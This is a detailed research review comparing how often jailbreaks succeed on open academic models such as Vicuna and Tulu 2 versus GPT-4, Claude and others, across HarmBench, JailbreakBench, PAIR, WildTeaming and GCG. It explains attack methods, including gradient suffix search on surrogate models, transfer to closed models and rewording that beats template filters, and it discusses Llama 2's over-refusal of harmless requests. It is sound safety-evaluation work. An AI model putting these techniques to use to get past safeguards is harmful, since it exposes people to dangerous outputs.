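The models differ in how much jailbreaks raise their compliance. The next table shows each model's compliance with direct requests, in per cent, and the average uplift, in rounded percentage points, from the seven jailbreaks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on every model. The averages are calculated from the paper's results and don't appear in the paper itself.

| Model | Standard: direct | Standard: average uplift | Contextual: direct | Contextual: average uplift |
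|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | −10 | 86.0 | −4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | +34 | 52.0 | +14 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5 | +38 | 43.0 | +17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November) | 35.0 | +1 | 62.0 | −18 |
| GPT-4 (June) | 10.0 | +17 | 52.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 7.0 | +22 | 20.0 | +18 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | +10 | 27.0 | +9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | +5 | 3.0 | +15 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | +1 | 3.0 | +1 |

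On standard requests, the seven jailbreaks succeeded 52% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 27% on the June GPT-4. Less than 4 points of that 25-point gap come from Vicuna's higher compliance with direct requests. The other 21 come from uplift, the amount by which the jailbreaks raised the success rate above that of simply asking. Vicuna 13B refused direct harmful requests nearly as often as GPT-4, but the jailbreaks overcame its refusals much more often.

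The seven jailbreaks succeeded 73% of the time on Zephyr, 46 percentage points more than on GPT-4. Zephyr's gap with GPT-4 is different because it was even wider on direct requests, at 73 points. The high success rates on Zephyr are therefore good evidence that its developers did not train it to refuse, but very weak evidence of how well refusals withstand attack.

The best attack can add as much to the success rate on a frontier assistant as on Vicuna, even when the assistant's baseline is low. TAP-Transfer raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo by 75 points, from 7.0% to 81.9%, and on Vicuna 13B by 66 points. However, the attack was developed against GPT-4, which gives it an advantage there.

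### Jailbreaks that made success less likely

Uplift can also be negative. The hand-written templates cut the success rate on the November GPT-3.5 from 35.0% to 2.7%, and on the June GPT-4 from 10.0% to 3.9%. The drop on GPT-3.5 was larger for contextual requests, from 62.0% to 4.7%.

One explanation is that OpenAI had trained these models, or added some other safeguard, to recognise well-known templates. The best evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who supplied HarmBench's templates. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and tested them on several models. On the ChatGPT version released on 6 November 2023, 70.9% of the prompts had success rates below 10%, and they inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. They also found that small wording changes raised the success rate of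 the most effective prompts from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, as would be expected if the safeguard responded to the familiar text and not to the harmful request inside it.

HarmBench's results for GPT-3.5 fit this account. Between June and November, compliance with plain requests rose from 16.5% to 35.0% while success under the templates collapsed, so the cause cannot be a general increase in caution. But neither study examined the model's internals or had confirmation from OpenAI, and Mazeika and colleagues do not explain the drop. Template recognition remains an inference for the November GPT-3.5. The inference is weaker for the June GPT-4, because Shen and colleagues' finding about November does not cover that earlier release.

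Recognition of the templates also can't explain every case. The templates lowered the rate on Koala 7B from 49.5% to 31.6%, and there is no sign that anyone updated Koala to block them. Koala 13B, trained with the same recipe, became more compliant under the templates. Shen and colleagues' jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, and the smaller Koala may have failed to pick out the request from so much text.

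Persuasive rewording (PAP) lowered the success rate even on Zephyr, from 83.0% to 31.1%. Zephyr hardly refused anything, so refusals are unlikely to explain the drop. The rewording probably softened some requests so much that the answers no longer contained the harmful behaviour, and HarmBench's judge would have been correct to count those as failed attacks.

In 2026, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with eleven known kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but it fell for three of the five larger models. They suggest that the drop could reflect genuine robustness, failure to interpret the altered prompt, refusals triggered by the look of the jailbreak, or effects of the judge or of how the model generates text, but they do not choose between these explanations. They note that a developer might train a model to reject anything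 resembling a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Researchers could test for this by putting harmless requests into the same templates and counting the refusals.

Negative uplift gives limited protection, because an attacker can drop the template and ask plainly. That would have worked 35% of the time on the November GPT-3.5.

### When the request comes with context

Most models in HarmBench complied with plain contextual requests far more often than with plain standard ones. Compliance rose from 10.0% to 52.0% for the June GPT-4 and from 13.5% to 43.0% for Vicuna 13B. GPT-4 complied with more contextual requests than Vicuna 13B, but there were only 100 of them, so the 9-point gap could be chance. Zephyr already complied with 83.0% of standard requests, which left little room for an increase, and it complied with 86.0% of contextual ones. Claude 2 rose from zero to 3.0%.

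These baselines largely explain why GPT-4's advantage over Vicuna nearly disappeared on contextual requests. The seven jailbreaks averaged 52% on the June GPT-4, the same as plain requests. Some of the jailbreaks helped, with TAP-Transfer reaching 74.7%, but the templates and PAP did worse than plain requests. GPT-4's main weakness on these contextual requests was that it often did not refuse them even without a jailbreak.

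A contextual request often looks like ordinary office work, such as rewriting a paragraph or drafting an email from a profile. Training a model to refuse short, blatant requests may not teach it to refuse these. That would explain the pattern on both GPT-4 and Vicuna, though HarmBench does not test this explanation. The November GPT-4 Turbo complied with only 20.0% of the plain contextual requests, and Llama 2 7B Chat with 3.0%, so the pattern was not inevitable.

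### The limits of subtraction

A high baseline caps uplift. No attack can add more than 17 points on Zephyr, whereas on Vicuna 13B there is room for 86.5. An alternative is to divide the uplift by the room available:

(ASR under attack − direct ASR) / (100 − direct ASR)

AutoDAN's success rate was 97.5% on Zephyr and 82.5% on Vicuna 13B, compared with 83.0% and 13.5% for simply asking. Its uplift was therefore 14.5 points on Zephyr and 69.0 on Vicuna, or 85% and 80% of the largest possible gain on each model. Zephyr's uplift was smaller because it refused few direct requests, not because it was more robust. The refusals it did give were about as fragile as Vicuna's.

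The cap does not explain every small uplift. The success rate on SOLAR could have risen by 26 points. AutoDAN raised it by 19 and GCG by only one, so GCG was evidently a poor attack on that model.

A net figure also doesn't show which requests changed, so quite different attacks can have the same uplift. Zephyr complied with 166 of the 200 standard requests when asked directly and with 181 under GCG, a net gain of 15. GCG may have overcome 15 refusals and caused no new failures, or overcome all 34 refusals and caused 19 new failures. Mazeika and colleagues have published request-by-request verdicts for 140 of the behaviours, so other researchers can check some of these cases.

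The results for templates are also averaged across templates. Shen and colleagues found five prompts with success rates of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a set of templates can have a negative average uplift and still contain a few that work very well.

Subtracting the success rate of direct requests would cancel most of a judge's errors if the judge made them at the same rate with and without the jailbreak. If it wrongly flags 5% of all refusals as successes, the measured uplift is 95% of the true uplift. But jailbreaks change the kind of answer a model gives, and judges disagree about unusual answers. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, direct requests to Vicuna 7B succeeded 30% of the time by keyword matching, 4% by the trained classifier and 24% by the StrongREJECT instructions. The measured uplift from translating the requests into low-resource languages was +70 points by keyword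 matching and −18 points by the StrongREJECT instructions.

The choice of judge can even change which model an attack seems to weaken more. Under the three judges, GCG's uplift was 60, 32 and 10 points on Vicuna, and 34, 4 and 18 on Llama 2. GCG added more on Llama 2 than on Vicuna under the StrongREJECT instructions, although its success rate was still higher on Vicuna. With 50 requests per model, the reversal may be noise, but uplift clearly depends on the judge at least as much as ASR does.

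Part of an attack's uplift may also come from trying repeatedly, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the methods under comparison equal numbers of responses. In their main test, Llama 2's direct-request success rate was zero under all three judges, but it was much higher after 100 tries. Repeated attempts probably don't explain GCG's 73.5 points on Vicuna 13B, because HarmBench's open models give the same answer whenever the same request is repeated.

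## Do other studies find the same gap?

Four other studies tested Vicuna and GPT-4 side by side. In three of them, jailbreaks succeeded more often on Vicuna, by 11 to 90 percentage points depending on the attack. The fourth, Shen and colleagues' test of hand-written prompts, found practically no difference. One of the four also covers Tulu 2, which HarmBench left out.

### Hand-written jailbreaks from the web

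Shen and colleagues sorted their collection of jailbreak prompts into 131 groups of similar wording and took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each of these 55 prompts with 390 questions written by GPT-4, 30 for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. They ran each combination five times, which produced 107,250 responses per model.

The targets included an early Vicuna 7B, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and ChatGLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. ChatGLM also judged whether each response answered the question. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

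| Model | Direct question | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 7B | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |

Vicuna scored three points below GPT-4 with the average prompt and five points below with the best one. In HarmBench, hand-written templates succeeded 47.5% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 3.9% on the June GPT-4. The two Vicuna results are fairly close, so the conflict is mostly in the GPT-4 results.

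The choice between best and average prompts does not explain the lack of a gap. The best prompts succeeded nearly every time on both models, which leaves no room for a gap, but the average success rates are well below 100% and show no gap either.

The questions are a more promising explanation, because many of them are mild. Six of the 13 subjects resemble HarmBench's requests: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and violations of privacy. The other seven include legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which chat models often help with. Souly and colleagues also criticise some questions as impossible to answer. One asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. The next table gives averages for the two groups of subjects, calculated from the paper's results for each subject.

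| Model | Six serious subjects: direct | Six serious subjects: average jailbreak | Seven other subjects: direct | Seven other subjects: average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 27 | 58 | 65 | 72 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13 | 55 | 71 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 9 | 60 | 69 | 76 |

On the serious subjects, Vicuna answered direct questions about twice as often as GPT-4 and three times as often as GPT-3.5. The mild questions had hidden this difference. But with a jailbreak, the three models' answer rates were within five points of one another even on the serious subjects, so the question set cannot explain the missing gap.

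The models' release dates explain more of the gap. Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The average prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version, while the rate for direct questions stayed at 41% or 42%. If they had compared Vicuna with the November version alone, they would have reported a gap of 55 points.

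About 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT, one of the websites in the collection, named GPT-3.5 as their target. The prompts were therefore at their strongest against OpenAI's models in March 2023, and by November OpenAI had apparently found a way to block most of them. Shen and colleagues also put harmless questions, such as what 1 plus 1 equals, into prompts that no longer worked. The November version refused those too, which is further evidence that OpenAI's safeguard recognised the templates themselves.

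One discrepancy remains even when the dates match. HarmBench reports a 25.9% success rate for hand-written templates on the June GPT-3.5, far below the 67.1% that Shen and colleagues found for the same version. Their judge, ChatGLM, may account for a small part of this. On 400 responses that they labelled by hand, it was right 89.8% of the time, and the error rates they report imply that it counted about one failed response in seven as a success. Errors on that scale would raise a true rate of 26% to about 35%, well short of 67%. The milder questions and a different selection of prompts probably also contributed, but neither paper has the data to determine how much.

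### Prompts written for each target

Well-known jailbreak templates put a model at a disadvantage if nobody has updated it to block them. PAIR largely avoids this problem because it generates new prompts for each target. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The paper's 2024 revision tested seven models on 100 harmful requests, with Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as the judge.

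They also tried ten popular templates from the website Jailbreak Chat on the same requests, and ran PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench with Vicuna 13B as the attacker. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Model | PAIR, 100 requests | Ten templates, average | PAIR, 50 AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88 | 56 | 100 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 17 | 72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 51 | 20 | 60 |
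| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 48 | 3 | 62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

PAIR's success rate was 40 percentage points higher on Vicuna than on GPT-4 for the 100 requests, and 38 points higher for AdvBench. Its successful searches took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and about 24 on GPT-4. The gap with the templates was 53 points, which fits the explanation that OpenAI had blocked many of them by then.

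The order of the models is mostly the same as in HarmBench, with Vicuna jailbroken most often and Llama 2 Chat and Claude least often. The exception is Gemini Pro. PAIR succeeded on it 73% of the time here and 35.6% of the time in HarmBench, so it was closer to Vicuna here but to GPT-4 in HarmBench. Different filter settings or a change in the model between the tests could explain the difference, but there is no direct evidence for either.

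Chao and colleagues compared Llama Guard's verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. Llama Guard missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7% of the failed attempts as successes. They accepted the misses because they considered it more important not to count harmless answers as jailbreaks. The misses may matter less for PAIR than for a single-attempt attack, since the attacker tries again. But more attempts also give the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. The success rates of 0% to 4% on Claude and Llama 2 suggest that this seldom happened with outright refusals.

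Each model ran with its default system prompt, if it had one, so the prompts differed. Llama 2's included fairly long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna's included only an instruction to give helpful, detailed and polite answers, and GPT-4's described it as a helpful assistant. Some of Llama 2's resistance may therefore come from its system prompt rather than its training. The gap between Vicuna and GPT-4 is easier to interpret because neither model was instructed to refuse anything.

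### The same 100 requests with four attacks

The 100 requests come from the benchmark *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). All six inventors of PAIR were on that team, so the two papers are not independent. The requests cover ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, with ten requests in each. The team wrote 55 of them and took the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition.

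JailbreakBench tests the same versions of Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the PAIR paper, but uses Llama 3 70B as the judge. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last attack in the table, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines a hand-written prompt with an automated random search.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular template from Jailbreak Chat | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
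| GCG | 80 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| PAIR | 69 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| Prompt with random search | 89 | 90 | 93 | 78 |

The template produces a 90-point gap, the widest in any of these studies. JailbreakBench says OpenAI probably patched the template because it was so popular. If so, the gap is weak evidence of how either model would handle a jailbreak its developers had never seen.

The team could run GCG directly on Vicuna, but they had to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the text it had found on Vicuna. The 76-point gap under GCG is therefore not a like-for-like comparison.

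Random search nearly closed the gap, succeeding 89% of the time on Vicuna, 78% on GPT-4 and 90% on Llama 2 Chat, up from almost zero on Llama 2 Chat without it. The models differed more in the number of queries needed, which averaged 2 for Vicuna, 25 for Llama 2 and about 1,000 for GPT-4. These counts exclude the work of designing the prompt and finding a starting point for the search. A low success rate under the other three attacks evidently did not mean that a model was safe from a better attack.

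To test whether the models refused too much, the team also wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Vicuna refused 9% of them, while Llama 2 Chat refused more than 60%. Some of these requests are borderline, and developers might disagree about them, but part of Llama 2's resistance seems to come from a general tendency to refuse sensitive subjects. Any model trained to refuse nearly everything would look robust in a jailbreak test, so a low attack success rate is more impressive in a model that still answers harmless questions.

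JailbreakBench also shows how much a system-level defence can change the comparison. The team applied the same safeguards to all four models and reused the prompts that had worked without them. With Erase-and-Check, a safeguard that screens shortened versions of the input, PAIR's success rate fell from 69% to zero on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-4. Random search still succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 10% on GPT-4. The attackers had not adapted their prompts to the safeguard, so the true protection is probably weaker. Still, much of Vicuna's disadvantage would disappear if its deployer added a filter.

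### Tulu 2

The first direct evidence on Tulu 2 comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at AI2, the University of Washington and two other universities. They found about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics in public logs of conversations between users and chatbots. In their attack, also called WildTeaming, an attacker model rewrites a request using several of these tactics at once.

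The researchers used 159 of HarmBench's standard requests and judged the responses with HarmBench's classifier. The Tulu model is the 7B version with DPO. The table gives success rates in per cent. The researchers could not run GCG on GPT-4 and did not run AutoDAN on it.

| Model | WildTeaming | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 96.9 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 51.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 93.1 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
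| Mistral 7B | 95.0 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 79.9 | 78.6 | – | – |

Tulu 2 was about as easy to jailbreak as Vicuna under three of the four attacks. Under WildTeaming, the two models differed by six requests out of 159, which could be chance. Tulu 2 and GPT-4 differed by 27 requests, which is very unlikely to be chance. Tulu 2's low toxicity rate on ToxiGen did not predict how it would respond to an attack.

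GCG succeeded much less often on Tulu 2 than on Vicuna, but the other three attacks all succeeded at least 94% of the time, so the GCG result is little evidence of robustness. Testing with GCG alone would have made Tulu 2 look much safer than Vicuna.

The WildTeaming attack may have had a slight advantage against Tulu 2. Its tactics came from user prompts selected because they had drawn a harmful response from a 7B version of Tulu 2, which the researchers describe as lightly safety-trained. PAIR involved no such selection and still reached 95.0%, so the advantage cannot have mattered much.

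The comparison has no column for direct requests, so it is less clear how many refusals the attacks had to overcome. Tulu 2 might be like Vicuna, which refused most direct requests but complied with jailbreaks, or like Zephyr, which refused few direct requests to begin with.

All of these rates are high compared with HarmBench's. In HarmBench, PAIR succeeded 65.5% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 38.5% on the June GPT-4, compared with 94.3% and 78.6% in WildTeaming, although both used the same judge and drew requests from the same set. WildTeaming counts the queries up to the first success, which suggests that a request counted as broken if any one of many attempts succeeded. Counting this way would raise both rates and narrow the gap between the models, which is 27 points in HarmBench and 16 in WildTeaming.

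For example, suppose each attempt independently succeeds 40% of the time on an academic model and 10% of the time on a frontier assistant. The gap is 30 points after one attempt. After 30 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded at least once on nearly every request to the academic model and on about 96% of requests to the assistant, so the gap shrinks to about 4 points even though neither model has changed.

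*WildTeaming at Scale* includes a measure that is harder to saturate. Let A_i be the percentage of requests for which the attacker finds at least i clearly different successful prompts within 30 attempts. The measure is the average of the first five:

(A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5) / 5

Under WildTeaming attacks, this measure is 88.1 for Vicuna, 87.8 for Tulu 2 and 60.1 for GPT-4. Both academic models are about 28 points above GPT-4, roughly twice the gap in ordinary success rates. Someone who kept trying could usually jailbreak GPT-4, but there were fewer ways to do it.

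The number of attempts can distort comparisons between attacks in the same way. In tests on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting a request beat embedding it in a fictional story by 32 points. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request, the rewriting attack was 50 points behind. They had also changed how the rewriting search was organised, so the limit may not be the only cause.

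### What a stricter judge changes

The StrongREJECT evaluator by Souly and colleagues can fail an answer that keyword matching would count as a successful jailbreak. For example, a vague answer rated 2 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for convincingness scores 0.375, below a pass mark of 0.5.

In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the measured success rate of a rewriting attack depended on the scoring method. On Vicuna 7B, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests by keyword matching and on 64% by the StrongREJECT instructions. On Llama 2 7B, the rate fell from 66% to zero. The stricter method thus doubled the gap between the models, from 32 points to 64. Its accuracy is uncertain because the study applied the StrongREJECT instructions with Qwen3-30B, not the model that Souly and colleagues had validated.

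To check their evaluator, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks. They had planned to use only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B Chat, but so few of the jailbreaks worked on these models that they added Dolphin, a version of Mixtral trained to remove its safety fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 too high on average, and the judging instructions from the PAIR paper scored them 0.15 too high. HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT were both within about 0.01 of the human average.

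This is reassuring for HarmBench and WildTeaming, which both rely on that classifier. The classifier did worse in a test by the JailbreakBench team, where it wrongly flagged 26.8% of the responses that experts considered harmless. Many of those errors came from 100 benign exchanges the team had added to the test. HarmBench contains no benign requests, so false flags should affect its results much less.

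*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators that run on the same language model and finds that their agreement with human labels still differs substantially. StrongREJECT was among the best. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller criteria and scores them separately, was the most accurate on both of the study's datasets. An evaluator's accuracy therefore depends on its instructions as well as the model it runs on.

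PAIR's results on the 100 shared requests suggest how much a change of judge can affect a comparison with frontier assistants. The PAIR paper used Llama Guard as the judge and JailbreakBench used Llama 3 70B, but the requests, target versions and attacker model were the same. Between the two papers, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 69% on Vicuna and from 48% to 34% on GPT-4, but rose from 51% to 71% on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore went from 37 points below Vicuna to 2 points above it. The attack has a random element and was run separately for each paper, so the judge may not account for the whole change. The gap between Vicuna and GPT-4 changed much less, from 40 points to 35.

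### The differences side by side

The table compares Vicuna and Tulu 2 with GPT-4 because all the studies tested some version of GPT-4. Differences are in percentage points, and a positive number means the attack succeeded more often on the academic model. The HarmBench rows use Vicuna 7B.

| Attack | Study | Academic model | GPT-4 version | Difference | Same attack conditions for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
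| Hand-written, average of 55 | Shen and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | March 2023 | −3 | Yes |
| Hand-written, average | Mazeika and colleagues, HarmBench | Vicuna 7B | June 2023 | +44 | Yes |
| Hand-written, average of ten | Chao and colleagues, PAIR paper | Vicuna 13B | January 2024 | +53 | Yes |
| Hand-written, one template | Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Vicuna 13B | January 2024 | +90 | Yes |
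| PAIR | Mazeika and colleagues, HarmBench | Vicuna 7B | June 2023 | +27 | Yes |
| PAIR | Chao and colleagues, PAIR paper | Vicuna 13B | January 2024 | +40 | Yes |
| PAIR | Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Vicuna 13B | January 2024 | +35 | Yes |
| PAIR | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Vicuna 7B | June 2023 | +16 | Yes |
| PAIR | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Tulu 2 7B | June 2023 | +16 | Yes |
| WildTeaming | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Vicuna 7B | June 2023 | +13 | Yes |
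| WildTeaming | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Tulu 2 7B | June 2023 | +17 | Yes |
| Prompt with random search | Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Vicuna 13B | January 2024 | +11 | Yes, but far more queries for GPT-4 |
| GCG | Chao and colleagues, JailbreakBench | Vicuna 13B | January 2024 | +76 | No, transferred from Vicuna to GPT-4 |

Every difference except the one for GCG is a reasonable comparison of the two models in its row. Comparisons between rows are riskier. The +40 and +35 for PAIR can be compared because they involve the same requests and model versions, and so can the Vicuna and Tulu 2 results within WildTeaming. HarmBench (+27) and WildTeaming (+16) used the same judge and the same versions of both models, but apparently counted attempts differently.

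The four differences for hand-written prompts rise from −3 to +90 points as the GPT-4 version gets newer, but they don't all measure the same quantity. The prompts, questions and judges also changed, so the table cannot show how much of the rise came from OpenAI's updates. PAIR gives a better idea of the gap because it writes new prompts for each model. In all four studies that used it, the difference between Vicuna and GPT-4 was between 16 and 40 points.

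## How did attacks built on Vicuna reach closed models?

The GCG search needs the target model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI can run it on GPT-4. Zou, Wang and colleagues, who introduced GCG and AdvBench in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), ran the search on Vicuna and then tried the text it found on closed models. The text worked on about a third of 388 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on none of those to Claude 2. The paper's headline figures are much higher, mainly because they count a request as broken if any of four texts worked. Zou and colleagues did not develop all four on Vicuna alone.

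### Why the search needed a surrogate

Before this paper, most successful jailbreaks were hand-written. Automated searches had worked well against image classifiers, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Text is harder because a token can only be replaced, not changed slightly, and even a short text allows an enormous number of replacements. Zou and colleagues recount that earlier automated searches on chat models trained to refuse had failed to produce reliable attacks.

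Gradients make the search manageable by identifying promising token replacements. A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. Computing one means working backwards through the whole network, which requires the weights. Users of ChatGPT's website or API get text but no gradients. Some token searches work without gradients, such as the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, but that attack needed a great many queries to succeed on GPT-4.

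Vicuna was a convenient substitute for closed models because its weights were public and its training on ChatGPT conversations made it answer much as ChatGPT did. LMSYS claimed that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but that figure came from an evaluation by GPT-4 that the team called "fun and non-scientific".

Vicuna also refused harmful requests, as a surrogate must. In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter (2023), a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-wrote the paper, explained that his group usually ran the search on models with some safety training, because other models comply without much help. By this standard, Zephyr would have been a poor choice because it complied with most direct requests. Vicuna refused most of them, but attacks easily overcame its refusals.

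Zou and colleagues chose Vicuna without comparing many candidates. They say they picked their surrogates largely for simplicity and that other combinations could work too.

### What the search tries to achieve

GCG searches for text that, when appended to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing than by refusing. It does not target a particular harmful answer because there may be many suitable ones, the attacker may not know any, and text found by targeting one answer would fit only one request.

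The opening matters because a chat model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Once the model has agreed to help, an answer is a more natural continuation than a refusal. Kolter called it amazing that this was enough, since the objective doesn't cover anything the model writes after the opening.

The search can therefore succeed without producing a successful jailbreak, because the model might start by agreeing and then give a vague answer or refuse. The ASR depends on a judgement of the response itself, so it also tests whether the model went on to comply.

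The text GCG finds is mostly gibberish to humans, but Zou and colleagues noticed occasional fragments that read like an instruction to agree, which nobody had written in. Asking for agreement in plain words worked far less well than GCG's text, as shown in the results below.

The paper's title describes two properties of the attack. A *universal* text works on many different requests, including ones not used in the search. A *transferable* text works on models other than the one the attacker used to develop it. A text can have just one of these properties if, for example, it works for every request on Vicuna but none on GPT-4, or works on both models but for only one request. A text with both properties is more worrying, because one person with access to an open model can find it and anyone else can copy it.

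*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that this combination is why transfer from open models remains a serious weakness. Black-box methods such as PAIR write a new prompt for each request, and according to the paper, no black-box method can produce a universal jailbreak that works on large frontier models. This claim fits automated methods better than hand-written prompts. The best hand-written prompt in the study by Shen and colleagues worked on nearly every question they put to GPT-4, and writing it required no access to model weights. But developers can read and collect popular templates, whereas an automated search can keep producing new prompts.

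### Results on the surrogate itself

Zou and colleagues first checked that one text could work on many requests. They developed a text on Vicuna 7B using a small set of requests, then appended it to 100 others, where it succeeded 98% of the time. A second text, developed in the same way on Llama 2 7B Chat, succeeded on 84% of the new requests. Both texts worked almost as well on new requests as on those used in the search, where the rates were 100% and 88%.

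In the same test, AutoPrompt, an older token search, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2. GCG's 98% on Vicuna is therefore better evidence of Vicuna's weakness than of GCG's strength. GCG's advantage appeared on Llama 2, which had heavy safety training.

GCG did much better than AutoPrompt on a harder test, in which the attacker had to make the model output an exact harmful sentence. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded for 88% of 100 sentences and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama 2, the rates were 57% and 3%.

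GCG succeeded less often on Llama 2 when HarmBench's team ran it. When Zou and colleagues searched for a separate text for each request, they succeeded on 99% of requests for Vicuna 7B and 56% for Llama 2 7B Chat. HarmBench's team got 90.0% and 34.5% with the same kind of attack. They used different requests, a stricter judge and probably a later version of Vicuna, and it is unclear which difference mattered most. Both teams found that the attack worked much more often on Vicuna than on Llama 2.

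### From Vicuna to GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2

For the transfer test, the team ran two searches on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna together, which produced two texts. They developed a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another academic chat model built on LLaMA, and combined all three into a longer fourth text.

The table gives the ASR in per cent on 388 requests. The GPT models are the March 2023 versions. "Claude 1" is the paper's label for Claude Instant 1.

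| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with a plain instruction to agree | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text from Vicuna, better of two | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Text from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Longer combined text | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
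| Any of the four texts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The third row is the fairest measure of what Vicuna alone contributed. The text built on Vicuna added 32.5 percentage points to the success rate of direct requests on GPT-3.5, 26.5 points on GPT-4 and 31.7 on PaLM 2. These are large effects for text that nobody had adapted to the target and that needed no feedback from it. They are still far below the 98% success rate on Vicuna 7B, so the attack lost most of its effectiveness when transferred. The row reports the better of two texts, so an attacker who had only one and could not test it first should have expected somewhat less.

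Vicuna was nearly useless as a surrogate for Claude. The text succeeded on about 10 of the 388 requests to Claude 1 and on none to Claude 2. With Guanaco added to the search, the number for Claude 1 rose to about 146, while the rate on GPT-4 fell slightly. The choice of academic model evidently mattered a great deal for some targets, which is a clue to why the texts transferred at all. (The next section takes this up.)

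The longer text succeeded 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, far more often than any of the short texts, but it lowered the success rate on GPT-4 to 24.2%. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification, so some of its apparent resistance was confusion rather than refusal.

The team also tested whether a little human effort would help. One member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Claude 2 took more manual work. The paper opens with harmful answers from ChatGPT, Bard, Claude 2 and Llama 2, but the Claude 2 answer depended on a handwritten exchange before the harmful request. Without manual help, GCG succeeded on only 8 of 388 requests to Claude 2, even with all four texts.

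### What "any of several" does to the figures

The last row of the table counts a request as broken if at least one of the four texts worked. This is a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker could do, but it raises the figure less if the texts work on the same requests.

Suppose three texts each work on 30 out of 100 requests. Trying all three breaks only 30 if they work on the same requests, and 90 if each works on a different 30. If the successes are independent, the expected rate is

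1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 65.7%

On GPT-4, the four texts often worked on the same requests. The table gives success rates for three of them: 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes were independent, these three together would have worked on about 65% of requests, and the fourth could only have raised that figure. All four together worked on 46.9%. GPT-4 apparently resisted some requests whichever text was added, perhaps because their harm was easier to detect.

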